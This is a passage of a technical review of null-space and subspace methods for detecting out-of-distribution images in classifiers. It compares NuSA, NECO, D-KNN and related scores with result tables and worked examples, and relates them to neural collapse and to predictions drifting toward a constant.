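### The score on an unmodified ImageNet network

The test by Wang and colleagues avoids two of these problems. Its network was trained without a NuSA penalty, and the training data did not include the OOD images as classes of their own. The network is BiT-S-R101x1, a 101-layer ResNet variant that Google researchers had trained on ImageNet and released. It classifies 81.3% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. Its final layer has the same shape as ResNet-50's, with at least 1,048 null directions.

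Before computing the score, they moved the origin of the feature space to o = −W⁺b, which absorbs the bias. The score is then the cosine of the angle between z − o and the row space. The angle is 0° when z − o has no null-space component and 90° when it lies entirely in the null space.

The shift can change the score considerably, even when the bias has no effect on the predictions. If the three-feature example had the bias (1, 1), the new origin would be (−1, 0, 1), and the ID image would have the shifted features (4, 1, −1). Its score would rise from 0.683 to 0.839, and the OOD image's score would rise from 0.277 to 0.428. The class probabilities would stay the same, because this bias adds the same amount to both logits.

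On Textures, a collection of photographs of surfaces and patterns, NuSA had an AUROC of 95.50%. The scores that use only the class outputs did worse on the same network:

| Score | AUROC on Textures | AUROC on iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 79.80% | 87.92% |
| Energy score | 81.09% | 84.47% |
| Maximum logit | 81.66% | 86.76% |
| KL matching | 86.92% | 92.95% |

KL matching averages the class probabilities of the training images predicted to be in each class, and flags an image whose probabilities match none of these averages.

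This result directly supports the length claim on one test set, since the texture images mostly had the larger null-space fractions. It gives less direct support to the information claim, that the null-space component itself helps to identify unfamiliar inputs. The score is a ratio, so it can fall because the null-space part is longer or because the row-space part is shorter. After the shift, the row-space part is W⁺ times the logits, so one can calculate its length, ‖z_row‖, without knowing the null-space component. In principle, a short row-space part could account for much of the 95.50%. None of the four scores in the table measures ‖z_row‖, but they all trail NuSA by more than eight points, which makes this explanation less likely. A detector that uses ‖z_row‖ alone would test the explanation directly, but the comparison doesn't include one.

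It is also easy for a method to do unusually well on Textures. Wang and colleagues warn that an OOD set with one central theme is open to "hacking", meaning that a method may suit that theme and little else. Their evidence is that, on BiT, the best of nine methods beat the average of the nine by 10.5 points on Textures, but by about 6 on iNaturalist and on OpenImage-O, a more varied set that they built.

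### Why the score did worse on plants and animals

NuSA did much worse on iNaturalist, the photographs of plant and animal species. Wang and colleagues plot its AUROC there without printing the number, but they report that it was lower than another score's 76.76%, so NuSA must have been behind all four scores in the table.

Their explanation is that NuSA measures how far the features lie from the row space as a whole, regardless of which class the image resembles. To flag an unfamiliar species of bird, a detector may have to detect slight differences from each of the bird species in ImageNet, and these are more likely to appear in the logits. A texture without any object in it, by contrast, differs from all the classes at once.

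The length of the principal-subspace residual is the score that did better than NuSA on both sets. It also ignores the classes, so it is useful for checking the explanation.

Wang and colleagues took the shifted features of 200,000 training images and found the D perpendicular directions that captured the most of the features' squared length. These directions span the principal subspace. The residual is the part of an image's feature vector outside that subspace, and its length is the score. For BiT they chose D = 1,000, which leaves 1,048 of the 2,048 dimensions for the residual. The null space has the same number of dimensions if W has full rank.

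The two spaces differ even if their dimensions are equal, because the principal subspace comes from the training features and not from W. Suppose that, in the three-feature example without a bias, training images varied most along (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 0). The residual would then measure only the remaining direction, (1, 1, −2)/√6, which lies in the row space. It would be 1.63 for both (3, 1, 0) and (6, 4, 3). The difference between these two images lies entirely along (1, 1, 1), in the null space, and the residual would not reflect it because ID images often vary in that direction too. The NuSA score would reflect the difference, but it would also change with every harmless variation of the same kind among ID images.

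On BiT, the residual had an AUROC of 97.66% on Textures and 76.76% on iNaturalist. Its advantage over NuSA can't be attributed to the choice of subspace alone, because the residual is a length and NuSA is a ratio. An OOD image with very small features has a short residual even if its direction is unusual. Dividing by the length of z corrects for this. A fair comparison would use the same subspace with and without the division. Later research on activation subspaces compares weight-based and variance-based subspaces more directly.

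On BiT, the residual detected a dataset better when its average length on that dataset was greater. The average length was 4.65 for iNaturalist (AUROC 76.76%), 5.04 for OpenImage-O (80.58%), 5.16 for ImageNet-O (81.57%) and 8.16 for Textures (97.66%). ImageNet-O contains images that other researchers selected because they fool detectors. iNaturalist's photographs of plants and animals apparently stayed close to the subspace of ordinary ImageNet photographs, many of which also show plants and animals.

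Results on other networks complicate the explanation about fine-grained classes. The table compares the residual with the best of the four class-output scores on six networks. All figures are AUROCs in percent except the number of null directions, which is calculated assuming W has full rank.

| Network | Null directions | Textures: residual | Textures: best class-output score | iNaturalist: residual | iNaturalist: best class-output score |
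|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | 1,048 | 97.7 | 86.9 | 76.8 | 93.0 |
| RepVGG | 1,560 | 93.1 | 83.2 | 86.1 | 89.1 |
| ResNet-50d | 1,048 | 94.6 | 86.1 | 84.6 | 90.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0 | 92.2 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 98.7 |
| Swin | 24 | 91.3 | 86.9 | 98.9 | 95.7 |
| DeiT | 0 | 82.7 | 84.9 | 91.3 | 90.5 |

The residual did better on Textures than on iNaturalist for the three convolutional networks (BiT, RepVGG and ResNet-50d), but the reverse was true for the three transformers (ViT-B/16, Swin and DeiT). On iNaturalist, the residual roughly matched or beat the best class-output score for the transformers, which suggests that a score can handle fine-grained species even if it ignores the classes.

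Wang and colleagues point out that ViT-B/16 was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection with many more classes, which may have made unfamiliar species easier to recognise. Swin was also pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but DeiT was trained only on ImageNet's thousand classes, and its residual still detected iNaturalist images better than textures. Wang and colleagues suggest that ViT-B/16 did worse on Textures because transformers respond strongly to local patches, and a texture can share its patches with an object in a training class. Since both suggestions concern how a network forms its features, NuSA's failure on iNaturalist may be due as much to BiT's features as to the score.

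On ViT-B/16, a transformer whose final layer has no null space, the residual still had an AUROC of 98.6% on iNaturalist. Success with the residual is therefore not evidence about the null space.

Wang and colleagues left NuSA out of their main comparison of six networks and four OOD sets, so their evidence about it consists of one strong result and one weak result on a single network. The strong result shows that a large null-space fraction can indicate that an image is OOD without any special training. Neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in ordinary training, may explain why.

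### Other methods with "null space" in their names

Some methods with similar names use different spaces. In *Kernel Null Space Methods for Novelty Detection* (2013), Bodesheim, Freytag and colleagues project inputs onto directions in which all training samples of a class have the same value. Each class then maps to a single point, and an input that lands far from every such point is probably new. For example, if a class has two training samples with features (1, 2) and (1, 5), both have the value 1 along the first axis, so an input with the value 4 there would be suspect.

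This method uses the null space of the matrix that describes how samples vary within their classes. The directions in that null space keep the classes apart, so they are useful for classification, whereas the null space of W contains the directions that the classifier ignores. The kernel in the title is a function that compares two samples as if they had many more features. Directions without any variation within classes are easier to find when there are more features than samples. *Quantifying Overfitting* (Rezaei and Sabokrou, 2023) lists both this method and NuSA as uses of the null space for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but a result for one is not evidence for the other.

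The same caution applies to the residual. *NECO* (Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "null space" for both the null space of W and the space outside the principal directions of the training features. On ViT-B/16, the null space of W contains only the zero vector, while the space outside the principal directions has 256 dimensions if one keeps 512 of the 768 directions, as Wang and colleagues did.

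## Neural collapse and why training should empty the null space of familiar inputs

On BiT, texture photographs had larger null-space fractions than ImageNet photographs, although nobody had trained the network to make them differ. Ordinary training gives a reason to expect familiar inputs to have little length in the null space, but much less reason to expect unfamiliar inputs to have more.

### Where the rows of W come from

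Training adjusts W to lower the cross-entropy loss, which for one image is −log of the probability of the correct class. Let y be a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logits is p − y, so the gradient with respect to W has the same form as in GradNorm, with y in place of the uniform distribution:

∂loss/∂W = (p − y)zᵀ

Every row of this matrix is a multiple of z. Suppose a network gives three classes the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first class is correct. Then p − y = (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). One step of gradient descent with learning rate η adds 0.3ηz to the first row of W and subtracts 0.2ηz and 0.1ηz from the second and third. The loss can therefore change the rows only by adding multiples of training features.

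W also contains its random starting values, which can point in any direction. Weight decay, a common penalty of (λ/2)‖W‖² on large weights, gradually removes them by multiplying W by 1 − ηλ at each step. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the starting values shrink to 0.7% of their original size after 100,000 steps. The same shrinkage removes traces of features that the network produced early in training but no longer produces.

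Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, derive the end point. If the gradient of the loss and the penalty together is zero, then in the notation used here

W = (1/λn) Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)zᵢᵀ

where n is the number of training images. Each row is a weighted sum of training features. Now let v be perpendicular to all of those features. Every zᵢᵀv is zero, so Wv = 0. Directions that no training image uses thus lie in the null space, and an OOD image that uses one has a null-space component. In practice this holds only approximately, because ordinary training stops short of an exact zero gradient.

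The entries of y − p sum to zero, so the rows of W at this end point sum to the zero vector. The rows are therefore linearly dependent, and the rank of W is at most C − 1. If the network has more features than classes, the null space has at least one more dimension than the shape of W implies.

The converse does not follow, because training features can still have long null-space components. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and every image has the features (1, 0, 2) in the first class and (0, 1, 2) in the second. By symmetry, the final layer's row for the first class is a multiple of the difference between these vectors, (1, −1, 0), and the row for the second class is the negative of that row. The third feature cancels because it has the same value in both classes. Every training image then has a null-space fraction of 0.9, above the random baseline of 0.67.

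### What neural collapse adds

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, examined what happens when training continues after the network already classifies its training images correctly. They trained 480 networks of three types (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image datasets. Let μ_c be the mean feature vector of class c and μ_G the mean over all training images. As training went on, four patterns emerged, which they named neural collapse:

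- The features of each class shrink to their mean μ_c, so variation within classes vanishes.
- The centred class means μ_c − μ_G approach equal lengths and equal angles. The cosine between any two approaches −1/(C − 1), the widest separation possible for C such vectors. With ten classes the angle is about 96°.
- The rows of W become proportional to the centred class means.
- The network predicts the class whose mean is closest to z.

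Together, the vanishing within-class variation and the alignment of W imply that the centred feature z − μ_G converges to a multiple of W's row for the predicted class, as *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (Liu and Qin, 2023) proves. That multiple lies in the row space of W, so the null-space component of z − μ_G shrinks to zero.

In the example, μ_G is (0.5, 0.5, 2). Subtracting it leaves (0.5, −0.5, 0) for one class and (−0.5, 0.5, 0) for the other. Both have a null-space fraction of 0, down from 0.9.

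### The global mean can stay in the null space

NuSA does not subtract μ_G, so under complete collapse every training image has the same null-space component as μ_G. This component need not be small. When features are never negative, as in most ResNets, μ_G is zero only if every feature is zero on every training image.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *EPA*, locate the mean more exactly. They measure features from o = −W⁺b, the origin that Wang and colleagues used to absorb the bias, and show that under collapse μ_G − o is perpendicular to the space of the centred class means. The point μ_G is equally far from all class means, so a nearest-mean classifier cannot favour any class there. Since the rows of W span the same space, μ_G − o lies entirely in the null space. If α is the distance from μ_G to each class mean, every training image has the null-space fraction

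‖μ_G − o‖² / (‖μ_G − o‖² + α²)

which is one half when the two lengths are equal. Collapse thus makes the fractions of familiar inputs nearly identical, but not necessarily small.

Subtracting μ_G can reverse a detector's ranking. In the two-class example, an OOD image with features (1, 0, 0) has a null-space fraction of 0.5, so NuSA would rank it as more familiar than the training images, whose fraction is 0.9. Subtracting μ_G changes the OOD image's features to (0.5, −0.5, −2) and raises its fraction to 0.89, while the training images' fraction falls to 0.

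But subtracting the mean does not always help on real networks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues combine the entropy of the class probabilities with the angle between a feature vector and a principal subspace. When they moved the origin from o to μ_G, the average AUROC over three ImageNet networks and four OOD sets fell from 92.7% to 90.4%. They attribute this to ID features being longer when measured from o, so that the same amount of noise rotates them less. Their subspace also comes from the data and can include the direction μ_G − o, which the row space of W excludes under collapse.

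Detection also depends on test images, and the collapse may not extend to them. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the test features of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 did not collapse. A weaker trend towards collapse may be enough for detection. Liu and Qin found that centred features of CIFAR-10 images aligned more closely with the row of their predicted class than centred features of house-number images did. By epoch 50, a score combining this alignment with feature length had an AUROC of 94.4%, against 91.3% for the maximum softmax probability. They describe the clustering as less pronounced in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

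### What remains an assumption about unfamiliar inputs

OOD images contribute nothing to the training loss, so the derivation does not determine where their features lie. They could lie in the row space, as ID features do.

*Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) analyses what happens to OOD features late in training. It studies networks that learn groups of classes one after another, and treats forgotten classes like classes the network has never seen. Lanzillotta et al. argue that once the rows of W span the same space as the centred class means, the loss no longer changes the part of a feature vector outside that space. Weight decay then multiplies that part by 1 − ηλ at each step, for OOD inputs as well. The analysis therefore gives no reason to expect OOD features to be long in the null space. Since the theorem lets the features of individual OOD inputs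 keep varying within the row space, it implies that typical OOD null-space fractions would approach zero if training never stopped.

The proof assumes that an update along the class directions does not affect the other directions. In a real network, both depend on the same earlier weights, so a step that changes one part of z can also change the other. Zöngür and colleagues hold the rival view that training does not affect the null directions.

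Lanzillotta and colleagues also give a reason to expect large null-space fractions. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the mean features of classes not yet learned had almost no projection onto the space of the learned class means. A short row-space part raises the fraction even if the null-space part is short too, and Liu and Qin note that OOD features tend to lie closer to the origin than ID features. For example, if an ID image has a row-space part of length 10 and a null-space part of length 3, while an OOD image has lengths 1 and 2, the OOD image has the shorter null-space part but the larger fraction, 0.80 compared with 0.08.

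In that case, unfamiliar inputs would have larger null-space fractions, but the null space might add no information beyond the logits, because the logits already determine the row-space part.

Stronger collapse does not reliably improve detection either. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) found that CenterLoss, a training penalty that pulls features towards their class centres, harmed detection. Collapse may also suppress the features of OOD images. This is a particular concern for classifiers trained on one kind of image, for which *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes an especially severe form of collapse.

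### NECO

Ben Ammar and colleagues proposed a fifth pattern of neural collapse, in which the mean feature vector of an OOD dataset becomes perpendicular to the mean of each ID class as training proceeds. They tracked the average absolute cosine between these means in a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 and house numbers as OOD data. The cosine fell to low values in both networks, and fell further in the transformer. If all features are non-negative, as in a ResNet, the cosine reaches zero only when no feature is nonzero in both means, which is a demanding condition.

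Their score is

NECO = ‖Pz‖ / ‖z‖

where P projects onto the principal directions of the training features. A low value indicates an OOD input. The formula has the same form as NuSA, but with a subspace derived from the data instead of the row space of W. Ben Ammar and colleagues reason that collapse concentrates ID features in a few directions, so a detector can measure how much of z lies there and never has to identify the null space. The choice changes the subspace more than the principle, since the share of the squared length inside a subspace also gives the share outside it.

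Ben Ammar and colleagues also state a theorem that, under collapse and the fifth pattern, the mean OOD feature vector has a NECO score of zero. The proof relies on a lemma that projection onto principal directions keeps perpendicular vectors perpendicular, which is false in general. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but both project to (1, 0) on the first axis. The theorem's conclusion still holds if the principal subspace is exactly the span of the ID class means. As they acknowledge, the theorem covers only the mean. Two OOD images can each have a projection of length 5, but if the projections are opposite, their mean is zero. *BootOOD* (2025) objects that such methods depend on a strong assumption about angles, and separates inputs by feature length instead.

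The experiments compare NECO with other scores, including one labelled NuSA. The table gives AUROCs in percent, averaged over two OOD sets for the CIFAR networks and five for the ImageNet networks. The counts of null directions assume that W has full rank.

| Network and training data | Null directions | Energy score | NuSA as reported | NECO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 502 | 89.7 | 90.7 | 91.3 |
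| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 412 | 75.8 | 79.4 | 79.4 |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10 | 758 | 99.3 | 99.1 | 99.4 |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | 668 | 94.7 | 94.4 | 95.4 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1,048 | 49.5 | 59.2 | 78.9 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0 | 93.5 | 90.9 | 94.1 |

The last row casts doubt on the NuSA column. Without a null space, the true NuSA score is 1 for every image, so its AUROC should be 50%, not the reported 90.9%. Ben Ammar and colleagues may have used another subspace. They also give a different formula, √(‖z‖ − ‖z_null‖) / ‖z‖, which becomes 1/√‖z‖ when z has no null-space part and so depends only on feature length.

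If the other rows reflect null-space fractions, the ResNet-18 results support the length claim for a network with no special training. The ResNet-50 result, 80.9% on Textures but 44.6% on iNaturalist, would repeat the split that Wang and colleagues found on BiT. This ResNet-50 seems to have been unusual, because the energy score reached only 49.5% on it but exceeded 80% in other experiments with the same architecture.

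NECO's own results also need careful interpretation, because Ben Ammar and colleagues multiply the geometric ratio by the maximum logit to calibrate it. On the ImageNet ViT-B/16, the ratio alone reached 91.5%, the maximum logit alone 93.0% and their product 94.1%. On ResNet-50, the figures were 71.9%, 69.5% and 78.9%. Including the ratio therefore improved on the maximum logit alone for both networks, but the improvement on ViT-B/16 cannot have come from the null space of W.

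They also chose the number of principal directions that gave the lowest FPR95 on each OOD test set, which a deployed detector could not do. For the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, they chose 130 directions against CIFAR-100 and 250 against house numbers. Under complete collapse, the centred features would occupy only nine directions.

### D-KNN

NECO measures how much of a feature vector lies outside the principal subspace, but not whether that amount is unusual for ID inputs. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with D-KNN, which scores the principal and residual parts separately. D-KNN scales each feature vector to length 1, subtracts the training mean and splits the result into the two parts. It then adds the mean back to each part, rescales both to length 1, and measures the distance from each to its k-th nearest training neighbour.

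Let s be one of these distances. D-KNN standardises it using the mean m and standard deviation σ of the corresponding distances among ID inputs:

calibrated distance = (s − m) / σ

The final score is the average of the two calibrated distances, and a high value indicates an OOD input.

Collapse makes σ very small for the residual part. Suppose ID inputs have residual distances of 0.010 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.001, and principal distances of 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.10. An OOD input with distances of 0.015 and 0.30 would have calibrated distances of 5 and 0, and a final score of 2.5. An ordinary distance combining both parts would rise only from about 0.3002 to 0.3004, which is negligible next to the normal variation of 0.10. In a WideResNet, the principal directions had 28 times the residual variance on CIFAR-10 and 490 times on CIFAR-100.

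Dividing the residual distances by σ does not change their order, so their AUROC on their own stays the same. It does change their weight when D-KNN adds them to the principal distances. Peng and colleagues prove that the detection risk vanishes as σ approaches zero, but they assume a fixed gap between the average ID and OOD distances, which is the claim that needs evidence. Their proof also bounds only the share of ID inputs that the detector rejects. Bounding the share of OOD inputs that it accepts would require a limit on how much the OOD distances vary.

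The most striking result is on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where D-KNN lowered the FPR95 of ordinary nearest-neighbour detection from 31.3% to 2.3% with a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100. But the energy score had an FPR95 of 0.01% on the same test, so the logits already contained enough information to tell the digits apart from CIFAR-100 images. On a DenseNet, D-KNN raised the FPR95 on MNIST from 1.6% to 5.5%.

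Peng and colleagues also varied the weights of the two parts. Performance was best when both contributed and fell as either came to dominate, which suggests that the residual carries information that the principal part lacks. This supports the information claim only indirectly, because the split does not come from W. For CIFAR-10 they used C − 1 = 9 principal directions, which is the dimension that neural collapse predicts for the row space, but for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet they kept enough directions to cover 95% of the variance.

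The table shows their results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The averages cover seven OOD sets, and all figures are percentages.

| Score | AUROC, iNaturalist | AUROC, Textures | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.3 | 80.4 | 75.4 | 70.4 |
| Energy score | 90.5 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 64.1 |
| ReAct | 94.6 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 53.6 |
| NECO | 69.4 | 95.7 | 75.0 | 68.8 |
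| Nearest neighbours | 84.9 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 57.1 |
| D-KNN | 90.8 | 95.6 | 85.2 | 54.6 |

D-KNN had the highest average AUROC, although ReAct, which clips large features, had a slightly lower FPR95. NECO's average of 75.0% was no better than the maximum softmax probability's, with one of the best results on Textures but the worst on iNaturalist. These results fit Wang and colleagues' explanation for NuSA's failure on plants and animals, since nearest-neighbour distances compare an image with particular familiar images and a single ratio of lengths does not.

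## What happens to predictions when features move into the null space

NECO and D-KNN flag inputs whose features depart from the directions that familiar images use. Idnani, Madan and colleagues (2023), in *Don’t forget the nullspace!*, traced errors on new kinds of images to features in unused directions. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that predictions move towards a fixed guess as inputs become more unusual.

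Most of the OOD images in the two studies show familiar classes in an unfamiliar form, such as a sketch of a dog given to a classifier trained on photographs. Such a sketch is ID by the definition in OpenOOD v1.5. The studies are therefore evidence about OOD detection only if unfamiliar classes affect the features in much the same way as unfamiliar styles.

### Null-space occupancy and errors on new domains

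Idnani and colleagues studied classifiers trained on some domains (sources or styles of data, such as photographs or cartoons) and tested on another. They define the null space by the features learned from the training domains, not by W. They attribute errors to test data that lie in this null space, a condition they call null-space occupancy.

This failure appeared in several networks and on five datasets. RotatedMNIST contains handwritten digits rotated by different angles, and PACS combines photographs with paintings, cartoons and sketches. TerraIncognita contains pictures from wildlife cameras at different sites, DomainNet covers six visual styles, and ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of ImageNet classes.

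They then compared several ways of choosing the useful directions. Projecting intermediate features onto the directions with the highest training accuracy consistently improved performance on the new domains. Rezaei and Sabokrou instead describe the method as using orthogonal gradient descent on the network's weights to reduce null-space occupancy. The gradient descent may find the directions for the projection.

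The improvement implies that the removed components had been affecting the output, unlike z_null, which has no effect on the final layer's output. Directions that training features don't use can still influence a prediction if the weights along them are not exactly zero.

Suppose training images use only the first two of three features, and W has the rows (1, 0, −0.1) and (0, 1, 0.1), where the small third entries are left over from the random starting values. A sketch from the first class has the features (1, 0.8, 5). Its logits are 0.5 and 1.3, so the network picks the second class. Setting the third feature to zero changes the logits to 1 and 0.8, which makes the prediction correct. With enough weight decay, the leftover entries would vanish, the third feature would lie in the null space of W, and setting it to zero would no longer help.

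The results of Idnani and colleagues suggest that the feature vectors of unfamiliar images have components in directions that familiar images do not use. The results do not show that these components have no effect on the logits.

Idnani and colleagues also report that null-space behaviour offers insight into networks trained on poisoned data, which is data that someone has altered to corrupt what the network learns.

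Rezaei and Sabokrou later used angles to a null space to judge how well a network generalises, without access to its training data. For each test image, they measure the angle between z and the row of W for the correct class, and the angle between z and the null space of the other rows. If W has full row rank, this null space has one more dimension than the null space of W. If the rows of W sum to zero, the two null spaces are the same, because the correct class's row is a combination of the others. They take a low sum of the two angles as a sign of less overfitting, but their tests on corrupted images indicate that a less overfitted network does not necessarily generalise better.

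Some prediction errors on shifted data may originate before the final layer. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) reports that features from earlier layers often generalise better to shifted data than last-layer features, even when only ID data is available. If the later layers have discarded useful information, measuring z_null cannot recover it.

### Predictions that drift towards a constant

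Kang and colleagues compared a network's predictions on increasingly unusual inputs with the optimal constant solution, the single output that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, this output is the class frequencies in the training data, so each of ten equally common classes would get a probability of 10%.

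They trained networks on eight datasets, mostly images but also Amazon reviews. To measure how unusual a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The average probability this classifier assigns to the correct answer is 0.5 if it can't tell the two sets apart and 1 if it separates them perfectly. As this average rose, the networks' predictions generally moved closer to the constant.

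The experiment on Amazon reviews used only the test reviews that the network had misclassified, a choice meant to amplify the shift. This may have exaggerated the trend, because networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong.

Smaller outputs could explain the result in classifiers, since logits near zero give nearly equal probabilities. Kang and colleagues tested this by training networks to predict a number and a variance that expresses uncertainty. The predicted variance rose as the inputs became more unusual, which would not happen if the outputs were all just shrinking.

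#### Feature length and alignment with the weights

Kang and colleagues took two measurements inside the networks. Let φ be the features entering a layer with weight matrix W. The first measurement compares the average size of the layer's response to OOD inputs and to training inputs:

average of ‖Wφ‖² on OOD inputs / average of ‖Wφ‖² on training inputs

In the later layers, this ratio fell as digits were rotated further or more noise was added to CIFAR-10 images. The fall became steeper from layer to layer.

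The second measurement, the share of φ's squared length that lies along W's top singular directions (those to which W responds most strongly), also fell. This share would equal one minus the null-space fraction if those directions covered the whole row space. They cover only part of it, so the rest of the squared length includes directions to which W responds weakly as well as the null space. The result therefore supports the length claim, that unfamiliar inputs have larger null-space fractions, only approximately and only for altered images of familiar classes.

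The same trends appeared in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet when the test images were sketches and artistic renditions. They also appeared in smaller networks, whether they used batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither.

To explain why the predictions approach this constant, Kang and colleagues calculated the network's output when a late layer receives no signal and only the biases remain. This output closely matched the optimal constant. At the final layer, for instance, the logits Wz + b approach b as the row-space part of z shrinks. If 90% of the training images belong to one of two classes, biases of (2.2, 0) give that class a probability of 90%.

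The drift therefore makes a classifier less confident only when the classes are reasonably balanced. In this example, an input that barely activates the network would still have a top probability of 90%, and a detector based on the softmax probability might accept it.

The biases can also cause errors when the row-space part shrinks. Without biases, shrinking it in proportion lowers the confidence but leaves the predicted class unchanged. Suppose instead that Wz is (4, 0) and the biases are (0, 1). The logits are (4, 1), so the network picks the first class. If Wz shrinks to (0.4, 0), the logits become (0.4, 1), and the network picks the second class.

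#### The theoretical explanation

Kang and colleagues analyse the mechanism mathematically in deep ReLU networks that separate two classes and have no biases. Gradient descent with very small steps moves such a network towards the smallest weights that classify every training point with a sufficient margin. When the network is deep and wide enough, the weight matrices in these solutions are close to rank one. The output of a rank-one matrix depends on only one direction of its input, and every perpendicular direction lies in its null space.

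The first result is that, given enough training data, the average length of the training inputs' features has a lower bound that grows with the margin. The main theorem shows that a mismatch at a single layer is enough to shrink the network's output on OOD inputs. It identifies one direction per layer. If the OOD features at even one layer have an average length of at most ε along that layer's direction, the average size of the output is at most roughly a constant times ε, plus a remainder that depends on the depth.

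They then add a bias to the final layer and show that it is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training points with the smallest margin. If these points have the same class balance as the whole training set, the bias approximates the optimal constant.

Kang and colleagues hypothesise that OOD features miss the important directions, because training never optimises the network on OOD inputs. Neither the theorem nor neural collapse establishes that the features miss these directions.

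The theorem also restricts inputs to a maximum length of 1. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying every pixel value by ten multiplies the logits by ten, so without this restriction an input could be extremely unusual and still have very large logits.

#### Exceptions

Kang and colleagues found two cases in which the predictions moved away from the constant. In one, they altered digits with an adversarial attack, which changes an image in the direction that most increases the loss. The altered images had longer feature vectors than the originals throughout the network, perhaps because the attack aligns the features with the weights.

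The other case involved a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. Blurring the photographs moved its predictions towards the constant, but adding impulse noise lengthened the feature vectors and raised the predicted ages. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network may have responded to the uneven texture as it would to wrinkles. If so, the noise changed the features along a direction that the network used for its predictions, and a null-space score might also have missed it.

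*Exactness at Inference* (2026) makes an exception for networks without normalisation that predict an unbounded number from a few inputs. Their outputs diverge instead of settling on a constant. The paper also argues that settling is in one respect more dangerous, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible constant than a runaway output.

#### Using the drift to abstain

The drift toward a constant prediction can be useful even without measuring the null space. Kang and colleagues set a reward of 1 for choosing the correct class, −4 for choosing a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. For a network that predicts these rewards with ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction is −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining, which favors abstaining. As inputs became more unusual, the network abstained more often, and its advantage over an ordinary classifier grew.

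However, the ordinary classifier always had to choose a class. Choosing a class that has probability p earns 5p − 4 on average, which is positive only if p exceeds 80%. A classifier that abstained below this threshold would have been a fairer comparison. Kang and colleagues included a classifier that could abstain, but they calibrated its threshold on the OOD data, so it served as an upper bound.

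### What the scores register

The null-space component does not affect a score based on the logits, but the score can change when the row-space component gets shorter. The next table shows the possible cases for a W with rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and no bias, so that the first two features are the logits and the third is the null-space component.

| Input | Features | Energy score | Null-space length | Null-space fraction |
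|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | (4, 0, 3) | 4.02 | 3 | 0.36 |
| Length moves into the null space | (3, 0, 4) | 3.05 | 4 | 0.64 |
| Null-space part grows alone | (4, 0, 6) | 4.02 | 6 | 0.69 |
| All features shrink equally | (2, 0, 1.5) | 2.13 | 1.5 | 0.36 |
| Row-space part shrinks most | (1, 0, 2) | 1.31 | 2 | 0.80 |

When some of a feature vector's length moves from the row space into the null space, all three scores change. The energy score changes indirectly, because the logits shrink. It does not change when only the null-space part grows, which is the case that concerns Isaac-Medina and colleagues. When all features shrink by the same factor, the energy score falls but the null-space fraction stays the same.

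In the last row, the fraction rises even though the null-space part gets shorter. A detector that scores inputs as less familiar when their null-space part is longer would therefore rank this input as more familiar than the familiar image.

The absolute length can also be the better measure. If familiar images all have a null-space part of length 1 and row-space parts of length 5 to 15, their fractions range from 0.004 to 0.038. An OOD image with a null-space part of length 2 and a row-space part of length 15 has a fraction of 0.017, which is within that range even though its null-space part is twice as long as any familiar image's. Peng and colleagues designed D-KNN to counter a similar masking effect.

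The measurements by Kang and colleagues do not show whether null-space parts become longer or shorter on real networks. For example, if the row-space share of the squared length falls from 90% to 70%, the null-space share triples, so the null-space part gets shorter only if the total squared length falls below a third of its former value.

On BiT, OOD images mostly had longer principal-subspace residuals than familiar images, so the shrinkage of features did not cancel the signal. But Wang and colleagues found that some OOD images are easy to identify from the features but hard from the logits, and others are the reverse. Their method, ViM, therefore combines the residual with the logits.

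## FEVER-OOD, an attempt to remove the null space from energy-based detectors

ViM compensates for information missing from the logits by measuring the features separately. Isaac-Medina and colleagues instead tried to change the network so that the energy score misses less of it. They published their method, FEVER-OOD, as a preprint in 2024 and, with repeated experiments, at the International Conference on Computer Vision in 2025.

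The energy score does not change when a feature vector changes only within the null space. FEVER-OOD calls this a null-space vulnerability and measures its size by the number of null directions. Peng, Chen and Gu (2026), in *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?*, point out that this invariance does not make classifier scores weak, because the evidence that an input is out-of-distribution may lie in directions that the classifier uses.

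### Directions that barely change the logits

Some directions outside the null space are nearly as bad. The singular value decomposition of W gives perpendicular unit vectors v₁, v₂, … that span the row space, each with a singular value σᵢ, the factor by which W stretches it. The stretched vectors Wvᵢ are also perpendicular to each other. A shift δ that is perpendicular to the null space is a sum of terms aᵢvᵢ, so

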